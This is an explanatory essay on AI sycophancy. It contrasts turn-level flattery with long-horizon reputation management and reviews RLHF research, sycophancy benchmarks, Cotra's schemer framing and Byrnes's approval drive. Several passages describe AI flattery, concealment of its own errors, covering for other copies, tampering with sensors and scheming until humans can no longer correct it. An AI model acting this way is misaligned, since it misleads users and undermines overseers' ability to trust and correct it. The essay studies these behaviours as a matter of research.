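# Short-term flattery and long-term reputation management in AI systems

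## Two ways an AI might seek approval

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users, praise them or reassure them even when doing so is inaccurate or against the users' interests. Most researchers trace it to training in which developers reward replies that people like. Such flattery earns immediate approval. An AI system that planned further ahead, and wanted people to think well of it years from now, might be more honest, since lies tend to come out, or it might deceive more carefully and for longer.

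### The founder and the adviser

Suppose a founder shows the same adviser a business plan every month for three years. The plan assumes that nine in ten subscribers will still be paying after a year, but the founder's own figures show that half cancel within three months. At that rate the company loses money on the average customer, and none of the monthly revisions deals with the problem.

One possible adviser is a flatterer. In the first month, the flatterer tells the founder that the plan is impressive and that investors will love it, because the founder hopes to hear this. In month 14 the founder is discouraged, and the flatterer agrees that the market looks bad. A month later the founder is in a better mood, and the flatterer's advice becomes more optimistic. When the founder talks about putting family savings into the company, the flatterer praises the commitment. This is turn-level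 sycophancy, which means flattery, agreement or reassurance that wins approval within the current reply or conversation but sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests.

Another adviser wants the founder's good opinion just as much, but wants it in year three. This adviser expects the cancellations to hurt the company eventually, and expects the founder to remember then who gave a warning. At the first meeting, the adviser says that half the customers leave before the company has recovered what it spent to find them, and that no investor should see the plan until this changes. The founder is annoyed, which the adviser accepts for the sake of a better reputation later. Long-horizon reputation management means choosing what to say now for its effect on how others will regard the speaker much later. It does not always lead to candour. Suppose the adviser notices in month 10 that a market estimate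 it gave in month 4 was badly wrong, and that nobody else is likely to check. The adviser may well keep quiet, because admitting the error would damage some of the standing that its early bluntness earned.

An adviser who takes pride in honesty might give the first-month warning in the same words as the reputation manager, so a reader with only the transcript of that meeting could not tell them apart. They behave differently in month 10, when the proud adviser reports the mistake whether or not anyone would have found it. This adviser has self-image motivation, which means acting well because one takes pride in being that kind of agent, without planning to gain approval.

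At least one real system has behaved much like the flatterer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat reported that when one user described a joke business selling excrement on a stick, the model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000.

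### Reward and episodes

For a model in training, approval is usually a numerical reward. A scoring process rates each response, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the connections inside the model so that it would have scored higher. Developers repeat this millions or billions of times. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares this to hiring and training an employee rather than building a machine, because developers can see how well the model performs but usually know little about why. A high reward therefore shows only that whatever the model wants, if it wants anything, led to responses that scored well, and the model may not want reward itself.

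Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on people's judgements. Usually, people compare replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, and it scores far more replies than people could read.

An episode is the stretch of behaviour whose consequences can affect the reward that updates the model. If developers score each of the founder's meetings separately, each meeting is an episode. If they wait three years and give all the advice one score based on how the company fared, the episode lasts three years. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an analysis of systems that pursue reward by the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, places actions in the same episode when they share a reward, even if they come from different transcripts.

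Joe Carlsmith warns in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that training may not act on the unit developers call an episode. He describes a toy problem in which an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day labelled an episode. Policy gradients, a common type of training algorithm, teach the agent to take the point. Q-learning, another method, ignores reward from later episodes, so it should have the same result. Yet in experiments by David Krueger and colleagues, some Q-learning agents gave the points away almost 90% of the time. Developers therefore have to examine the training process to learn which unit it acts on.

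### Three meanings of "long-term"

The second adviser, the reputation manager, is a long-term thinker because it has a long planning horizon, meaning that it considers the consequences of an action far ahead. Its horizon runs to year three, while the flatterer's ends with the meeting.

The feedback horizon is a property of the training process, defined as how long after an action its consequences can still change what training reinforces. If the founder rates each meeting as it ends, and developers train only on those ratings, the company's collapse in year two comes too late for training to penalise the praise given in month one. Carlsmith points out that the horizon cannot be longer than the training run. A model trained from January 1 to July 1 cannot have been penalised for ignoring consequences more than six months away, because no update depended on them.

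A model trained on short-term feedback can still learn to plan for the long term. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn that goal, or it could learn to maximise gold coins over all time. A model with the second goal might score just as well in every ten-minute test. The word "myopic", which means giving no weight to consequences beyond a short horizon, is ambiguous because a myopic training process can produce a model that is not myopic.

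"Long-term" can also refer to how much an AI counts as itself. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each advising a different founder. An on-episode reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode only, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker also wants reward for future episodes or for other copies. If a founder asks a fresh copy to review last month's advice, a copy that cares only about the score for its own review has no reason to protect its predecessor. Redwood Research expects such a model to report misbehaviour by another copy, at least while developers could recognise it on careful inspection. A copy that cares about the reputation of the whole model has a reason to cover up any errors in the advice.

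How many copies of itself an AI cares about can vary independently of how far ahead it plans. An AI adviser might cultivate a relationship with one founder for three years without caring about any other copy, or it might care about all the copies running this afternoon but not about next week.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Cotra's essay is also the source of the best-known division of the motives that training might produce. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés or references to check and must design their own tests. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or satisfies the letter of the child's instructions, regardless of the consequences. Schemers have their own agendas and want access to the money.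 Even a long trial period does not separate the three, because sycophants will please the child throughout and schemers will behave well until the job is secure.

In Cotra's analogy of a child hiring an adult to run a company, the child stands for the people who train a powerful model and can judge it only by its outward behaviour. A sycophant model pursues human approval itself. If it gives financial advice, it might put customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. A schemer model seeks approval as a means to some other goal. In Cotra's example, a drug-design model develops the goal of understanding physics and chemistry, realises that further training could remove this goal, and does flawless pharmaceutical work until people can no longer correct it.

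The reputation manager fits none of these types neatly. It wants approval for its own sake, which is what defines the sycophant, but it plans like a schemer. It accepts a loss now for a gain years later, and may hide whatever would spoil that gain. In month 1, it gives the same advice a saint would. It differs from Cotra's schemer in an important way, because the schemer stops caring how things look once humans have lost control of it. An AI that values the founder's regard in itself still wants that regard when the founder can no longer dismiss it, though by then it might have unpleasant ways of securing it.

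Cotra's account allows for an AI that seeks approval over the long term. The sycophant in the hiring story cares about short-term happiness, but the sycophant models later in the essay may lie, cover up bad news and tamper with cameras or sensors so that results always seem good. If people discover this and punish it, Cotra thinks the models might simply learn to hide their tracks better, which takes foresight. "Sycophant" here combines an aim, approval, with a short horizon, but a system could have that aim and a longer horizon. An approval drive is a built-in reward for other people's liking or admiration (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls the proposed human version Approval Reward). It would give a system the aim without determining how far ahead the system plans.

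### Behaviour and motive

Cotra's types describe what a system wants. Most studies of sycophancy instead measure whether a model's output shifts towards the user, and such a shift does not establish that the model wants to please.

The word "sycophancy" adds to the confusion because it ordinarily means insincere flattery for personal advantage. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that AI researchers have kept the word without testing what it implies. They found five main ways of measuring sycophancy: giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, planting misleading keywords, pairing an image with a false description, and using a second model as the judge. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the resulting behaviour as sycophantic. Where that hasn't been measured, they recommend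 a plainer label such as "agreeableness bias".

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues have since done that checking in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. One of the eight final statements, that the chatbot "prioritized getting in A's good graces", is about motive. But the researchers dropped the statements about sincerity, the part of the dictionary meaning that matters most here, because those statements gave unstable statistical results. Raters' perceptions can also miss a chatbot's motive. In month 1 the reputation manager disagrees with the founder and questions the founder's assumptions, so it would probably score low on this scale even though it cares only about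 the founder's opinion of it.

Many researchers now define sycophancy by behaviour alone. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, treats it as a pattern in outputs because intent "is not directly observable in most empirical settings". The review counts Cotra's essay among the early writings that assumed a strategic agent. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user reveals a belief, preference or self-image; the model moves towards it; and the quality of the reasoning or correction suffers. By this definition, an adviser who sympathises with a tired founder but still points to the cancellations is not sycophantic.

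Sycophantic behaviour itself takes several forms. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement, in which the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which concerns how favourably the model evaluates the position or the person. A model can stop one and continue the other. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual challenges, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests social validation and the acceptance of a user's framing.

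Germani and Spitale (2026) go further in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* and deny that language models have any motive for flattery. They argue that models have no interests and no conception of advantage, so their structural tendency to go along with the user should be called "complacency". Their warning against attributing a human flatterer's motives to a pattern of text is fair. But their denial is harder to defend as a general rule, because researchers can test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it predicts will win approval.

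Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the process that grades the model) preferred one coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If the copies then differ in the direction the grader is said to favour, their beliefs about the grader are driving the difference. The team applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while the influence of the other authorities changed comparatively little. The test shows that a model is tracking the grader's preferences, but not whether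 it values the grader's approval for its own sake, as a sycophant would, or as a means to something else. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) conclude that when models defer to users on factual questions, they are largely failing to weigh evidence, giving the user's bare assertion too much weight, rather than seeking the user's approval. They gave four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions together with a user's false belief about the answer. They told the models either that the user would see their reply or that only a private grader would. A model seeking the user's approval should have deferred less when the user could not see the answer, but the false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The same claim also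 moved the models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user.

One limit of the experiment is that the models learned in both conditions that only factual correctness would count towards their score, which may have weakened any wish to please. A quiz is also very different from a conversation with a founder hoping for encouragement. The result does not rule out approval-based training as a cause of deference, because training that rewarded agreement could have left the models with a habit of deferring whether or not there is anyone to please.

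## How rating single replies produces flattery

Training can give a model a habit of agreeing with users even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer uses the founder's business plan as one of the requests in RLHF. The model writes one reply that praises the plan and another that points out that half the customers cancel within three months. A rater picks the better reply. Nobody checks a year later what happened to the company, so the model learns only from how the replies looked to the rater that day.

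### From comparisons to a score

The preference model turns these choices into scores. In a widely used version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that raters pick one reply over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If raters pick the praise 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the praise must score about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 1.5). Some raters may have liked the warmer tone and others may have shared the founder's optimism, but the score does not record these reasons, and both raise the score for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies, because that person is likely to share any mistake in it.

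Sharma, Tong and colleagues first described this process in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced it to the comparison data. After they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, people were still more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Preference models also gave higher ratings to replies that affirmed the user.

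That work mostly concerned beliefs that researchers could check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to personal advice, which often has no right answer. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Its test, ELEPHANT, compares models' advice with people's advice on the same questions. Averaged over eight models, 76% of replies offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human replies. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people.

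Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the top commenter said they had. The models cleared the person in 42% of these cases. One user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Preference datasets rewarded social sycophancy too. However, strangers on a forum can be blunter than a good adviser. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, also object that ELEPHANT can count justified warmth as a failure.

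Raters' preference for agreement is also fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a grader model to place each reply in three public datasets of human comparisons on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In all three, the two replies being compared were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

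Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, so the effect seems to depend on who the raters are and what they think their job is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

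### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A 60% preference sounds harmless, but optimisation can turn it into something close to a rule. RLHF usually balances a high score against staying close to the model's original behaviour. A number called β, the optimisation pressure, sets how much the score counts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse the ideal solution to this trade-off, which multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If there are only two possible replies, one agreeing and one correcting, this gives:

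new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × score gap)

Suppose the original model agrees with the founder 30% of the time, and the score gap is the 0.41 from the example above. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. The model agrees 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5, and 96% at β = 10, even though the raters' preference for the agreeing reply stays at 60%.

Real replies have many different scores. In this general case, optimisation increases agreement on a question where the user holds a false belief exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with e^(β × score) among the original model's replies. In other words, agreeing replies have to be over-represented among those that score highest. When β is small, agreement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones.

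Agreement does not always grow when raters usually prefer it. Suppose nine in ten corrections lose to the praise 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that it beats the praise 99% of the time. Raters still choose the praise in 54% of all comparisons. But the clear correction scores 4.6 points above the praise, which is enough to raise the average score for corrections above it too, so optimisation favours correcting the founder. The amount of amplification also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 5 and a gap of 0.41 would raise that to 7%.

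Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions, attached a user's mistaken belief or objection to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a preference model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and fell on those where correcting replies did, which were the majority.

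The analysis suggests subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the founder example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the gap and holds agreement at 30% whatever the value of β. But agreement is hard to detect reliably, and a model trained to score well could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as presenting only the facts that support the user's belief.

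Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a judge that followed written rubrics. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that their screening linked to sycophantic preferences. The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

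After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. Training widened the gap, which was only 0.3 points at step 10. But the effect is modest, and the researchers selected these values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

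### Where in training sycophancy appears

If rating replies were the only source of sycophancy, a model would show none before that stage of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, mainly using 13 saved versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five families. Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model that has learned to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and afterwards optimise it on preferences.

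Yao and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Whether a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly the sentence pushes it towards B and on how strongly the model favoured its original answer, so they measured both in log-odds instead of only counting changed answers. A model that favours the right answer over B by 20 to 1 has a lead of about 3. If the sentence pushes it 2 units towards B, it keeps its answer, but a model with a lead of 1.5 switches.

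Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and a professor's claim moved it more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training (everything after pretraining) mostly kept this ranking of sources. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two sentences, the same sentence had more influence on both the base model and its released descendant. Post-training also increased the models' leads by a factor of about two to twenty, so the released models changed their answers less often, even though they still gave weight to the claims.

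The pattern was different in conversation, where the researchers responded to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always when they were most certain. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they were unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. Naming a wrong alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

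Earlier studies disagreed about whether post-training makes models more deferential, partly because they measured different things. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues measured deference to opinions that users stated in the prompt. They found that large pretrained models already agreed with these opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. Researchers who challenge a model after it has answered tend to find that post-training makes it more deferential.

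However, preference optimisation is not always the stage responsible. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at every stage. The example conversations used for fine-tuning may also favour accommodating replies, particularly if people chose them for being pleasant to read, but the study could not identify which part of the training was responsible. In larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, claims in the question still influenced the models, and post-training still made them firmer. The study did not cover models that reason before they answer.

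### Longer conversations and stored memory

A model that optimizes only for the rating of its next reply can still become more flattering as a conversation goes on, because it bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. For example, a founder's first message may contain a business plan. By the tenth message, the founder may also have mentioned family savings, responded irritably to criticism and asked twice for encouragement. All of this is evidence of what the founder would like to hear, and a model that has learned to produce popular replies will use it, without needing to predict how the founder will feel next month.

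*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models over five turns with a benchmark called SYCON Bench. The benchmark records how long a model keeps its position (Turn of Flip) and how often it switches sides (Number of Flip). In one set of conversations, the model argued an assigned side of a debate, and the user then repeated the same disagreement four times without giving reasons. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, held its side for less than one turn on average and switched 2.6 times per debate, while the 72-billion-parameter version almost never switched.

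Post-training again made the small models less steady. When Llama-3.1-8B initially took its assigned side in a debate, the base version still held it on the second turn 94% of the time, compared with 45% for the post-trained version. The largest Qwen model instead became steadier after post-training, going from 89% to 100%. However, a model that changes its position on biofuels during a debate is not necessarily being sycophantic, and Pulipaka and colleagues criticise SYCON Bench for not distinguishing between giving in and justified changes of mind.

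The FIGS benchmark scores how a model responds to pressure and evidence separately from whether it acknowledges the user's feelings. A simulated user sends five messages in each of 500 scenarios, and a judge marks the model down both for yielding to pressure without new evidence and for ignoring good evidence. The eight models tested tended to yield under sustained pressure. When they were instructed to put accuracy first, their replies became cold and dismissive.

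The longest of these tests runs to 25 turns. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used a language model to play a stubborn user with a false belief, who brings a new argument every turn and never gives in. They counted a collapse when the model stated the false belief as a general truth. (The totals include a few cases in which the model did not know the right answer to begin with.)

| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
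|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

These totals can only go up, because a conversation counts as collapsed from the first time the model gives in. The collapse rate among conversations still going is more informative. For GPT-5.6 Terra, 27% of the conversations that survived the first five turns collapsed in the next five, and 15% of the remainder collapsed in the five after that. Its total rose because the user had more attempts, not because the pressure was building up, and the rate may have fallen because the model was more confident on the remaining questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did weaken, with 86% of the conversations that survived the first five turns collapsing in the next five.

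Stored information about a user can have a similar effect from the first message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a question from an invented person that was designed to invite agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the length of the input was not the cause. The profile had less influence when 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text separated it from the question. Shomik Jain and colleagues had also found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) that past interactions and memory profiles increased agreement.

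However, giving a model more personal information about a user does not always make it agree more. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of a user's personality and background. A judge then compared the replies with ones written without a description. On personal advice questions, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. The models often used the user's traits as reasons to question their view of the problem. In debates, the models became more open to the user's position, especially when the description suggested a user who wanted validation.

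Kelley and Riedl's debates also show that what the user does with personal information can matter more than whether the model has it. Over ten rounds of argument with one model, Qwen3 235B, giving the model a description of its opponent did not significantly increase how often it changed sides. It changed sides significantly more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience.

### Imitation and updating as rival explanations

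Imitation of human writing could also explain these results, alongside approval-based training. People often defer to experts and soften their criticism in writing, and a model that learns to predict human text could pick up the same habits. If imitation were the whole explanation, base models would show the behaviour before anyone had rated a reply, and its strength would follow human social patterns. The ranking of sources in Yao and colleagues' base models fits this prediction. But deference does not account for all of the effect, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the influence of a professor's statement. Imitation also does not explain why base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, while the post-trained versions gave them up.

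The other rival explanation is in-context updating, proposed by Shapira and colleagues and described earlier. It predicts that a credible source will move a model more than the user does, and that it will not matter whether the user sees the answer. Their experiments matched both predictions. Models also followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98%. A model that looks less sycophantic may therefore just be less willing to change its answer, whoever suggests it.

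Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism inside two small open models. From each model's billions of weights (the adjustable strengths of its internal connections), they selected 1,000 that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models deferred less to users, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed close to normal. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. This is good evidence that deferring to users on facts and accepting useful corrections partly share a mechanism. The two are not identical, because repeat selections for sycophancy alone overlapped by 70 to 85%.

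The single-question results in the study by Yao and colleagues also fit belief updating. Evidence of a given strength should shift a belief by a roughly constant amount in log-odds, so it should overturn weak beliefs more easily than strong ones. That is approximately what happened when the claim came before the question. In conversation, however, several post-trained models switched to the user's alternative almost as readily when they had been certain as when they had been unsure, which Yao and colleagues call compliance rather than updating. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception, since it was still less likely to switch when it had been certain.

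The reasoning that some models write before they reply is another reason to doubt that updating explains everything. Tang and colleagues found that this reasoning still contained the correct position at the moment of collapse in 50 to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on turn 12 to a user who insisted that traffic lights weigh cars. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Emotional appeals usually carry little evidence about the facts, yet they preceded a weakening of the model's position in 44% of turns, compared with 20% for appeals to logic. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so this was not a controlled comparison.

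If approval-based training contributes to flattery, optimisation should increase agreement where the scores favour it and reduce agreement where they do not. The best-of-N experiment confirmed this directly. The three explanations probably apply to different parts of the behaviour. Pretraining teaches models to use claims in their input, post-training makes many models give way when a user objects, and biased scores can strengthen either tendency. Excessive praise may be separate from these tendencies, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual deference also support flattering feedback or social validation.

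### Is this flattery myopic?

Training on ratings of single replies has a short feedback horizon, but as Carlsmith's example of the gold coins showed, this does not determine how far ahead the model itself plans. Such training also does not always reward bad advice. A rater who knows how subscription businesses fail could prefer the warning about cancellations because of what would happen in year two. Single-reply training favours flattery when the rater fails to foresee the harm or does not mind it.

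Some of the observed behaviour would be strange in a model managing its long-term reputation. An adviser that wanted lasting trust should avoid changing sides several times in front of the same person, as the small Qwen model did. Kelley and Riedl also wrote 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but also wanting extreme workouts. Over ten rounds of pressure, Qwen3 235B increasingly favoured the immediate preference. A model protecting its reputation would have reason to resist that pressure, since a user who got injured might later blame it.

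*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's expressed confidence in a claim follows the user's apparent belief. A score of 0 means that it does not follow at all, and 20 means that it moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief. Among leading models in August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5, statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 28 for GLM-5.2. All 18 models in the study deferred more when the user asked for a piece of work that assumed the claim was true. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and GLM-5.2's to 70.

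Botas and colleagues kept only requests where the truth mattered, which excluded requests for help preparing one side of a debate. A mistaken document can cause trouble long after a chat has ended, so a model concerned about later blame might take more care with it. However, the models may have learned to follow instructions without considering the consequences. Claude Fable 5's low score in conversation does not reveal its motive either.

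The evidence is therefore consistent with short-sighted flattery, and none of it requires a model that plans. But it is only weak evidence against planning, because the user never came back after the conversation in any of these tests. Even a model that cared about its long-term reputation would have had little to gain by protecting it.

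## How an innate desire for approval works in an agent that plans

RLHF may give a model only habits of agreement, but an AI could also have a built-in desire for approval, as people seem to. That desire could lead to flattery, but it could also make an agent plan for admiration years away, or take pride in being honest when nobody is watching. Steven Byrnes has given the most detailed account of how one drive could have all these effects. He works on the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn roughly as a human brain does. Whoever builds such a system has to decide what it finds rewarding, so Byrnes studies what people find rewarding about each other.

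### From a pleased face to a pleasing thought

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defines a reward as a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. An innate drive is an inborn circuit that sends these signals, while a desire is learned. If a thought is active just before a reward arrives, whatever the thought is about comes to seem good in itself, but only while it continues to predict reward.

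*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates Approval Reward with a conversation between a speaker and someone called Zoe. When the two are paying attention to each other, the speaker's brain produces a positive reward if Zoe seems to feel good and a negative one if Zoe seems to feel bad. The speaker therefore comes to want Zoe to like them and what they are doing.

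The reward then spreads to moments when Zoe is absent and the speaker only imagines what Zoe would think. Byrnes explains why with the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for the knowledge that one is somewhere behind you. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people could feel better by closing their eyes, and they would soon learn that an unseen spider is nothing to worry about. Since people don't learn this, Byrnes infers that the brain extends the unpleasant signal itself to related thoughts, so that thinking about the hidden spider feels bad every time. Imagined approval works the same way, so it brings a real reward and not just a prediction of one. For example, someone might realise an hour later that an important person's confusing remark was a compliment, and get the reward at that moment purely by thinking.

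This matters for planning because thinking about a plan can itself feel good or bad. A plan feels good if it brings a pleased Zoe to mind and bad if it brings a disappointed Zoe to mind. The speaker therefore leans towards the plan that feels good before doing anything that affects Zoe.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that we want people's approval in proportion to how much seems to be at stake when we deal with them. Byrnes's nine-year-old son, for example, craved his parents' laughter and admiration but hardly cared about the adoration of a four-year-old who often visited. Byrnes used to think that the desire was proportional to how much we admire the person. The two views usually agree, because dealing with someone we greatly admire tends to feel important.

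### How much of this is conjecture about the brain

The proposed circuit needs some way to connect the thought "Zoe is pleased with me" to a reward. This is difficult because genes must build the circuit before the person has met Zoe or learned what a compliment is. And everything the person later learns about Zoe is stored in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, without labels that an inborn circuit could use.

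Byrnes proposes that inborn detectors for faces, voices and eye contact first signal that another person, Zoe, is present. This signal briefly cuts off attention to the speaker's own bodily feelings, so if the idea of a feeling is active at that moment, the feeling is probably Zoe's. A predictor that has learned from the speaker's own pleasure then responds to the idea of Zoe's pleasure. If the speaker regards Zoe as a friend, the circuit sends a reward, which is larger if the encounter feels important.

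This circuit responds most strongly when Zoe makes eye contact or says "hey". It doesn't detect what Zoe is thinking about, but at those moments she is almost certainly thinking about the speaker. Byrnes argues that this is how a circuit that responds to other people's pleasure can teach someone to want their good opinion.

Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, and fairly comfortable with the idea about attention. He describes his account of the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has not identified the cells that would signal another person's presence, or those that would mark someone as a friend. The theory has also changed a good deal. In a note on an earlier essay about admiration, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he now says that very little of it is still worth reading.

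Researchers in other fields have reached similar conclusions about what pride is for. The UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride* starts from the fact that our ancestors depended on how much others valued them, so they had to weigh an action's direct payoff against its social consequences. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer told Andrea Estrada of UCSB's news service that pride "is an internal reward that draws us towards such acts", meaning acts that make others value us. His co-author Leda Cosmides added that people can't rely on discovering what brings approval after they act. This supports the idea of a reward that arrives before any approval does, but it isn't evidence for a particular circuit in the hypothalamus. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval also reinforced behaviour in early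 human societies, which helped pass on culture.

At least some of this behaviour may instead come from a separate motivation to follow norms, a possibility that Daniel Kelly examines in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*. If so, a person could keep a promise without any reward from imagined approval, and the drive for approval would explain less of human morality than Byrnes thinks.

### Immediate reward for distant plans

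An 18-year-old decides to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. In standard reinforcement learning, how much an agent cares about distant rewards depends on its discount factor. This is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the next period's reward relative to this period's. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, a reward 15 years (180 months) away has a weight of 0.95^180, or about one ten-thousandth. For the reward to keep half its value, the discount factor would have to be about 0.996 per month, or about 0.9999 per day.

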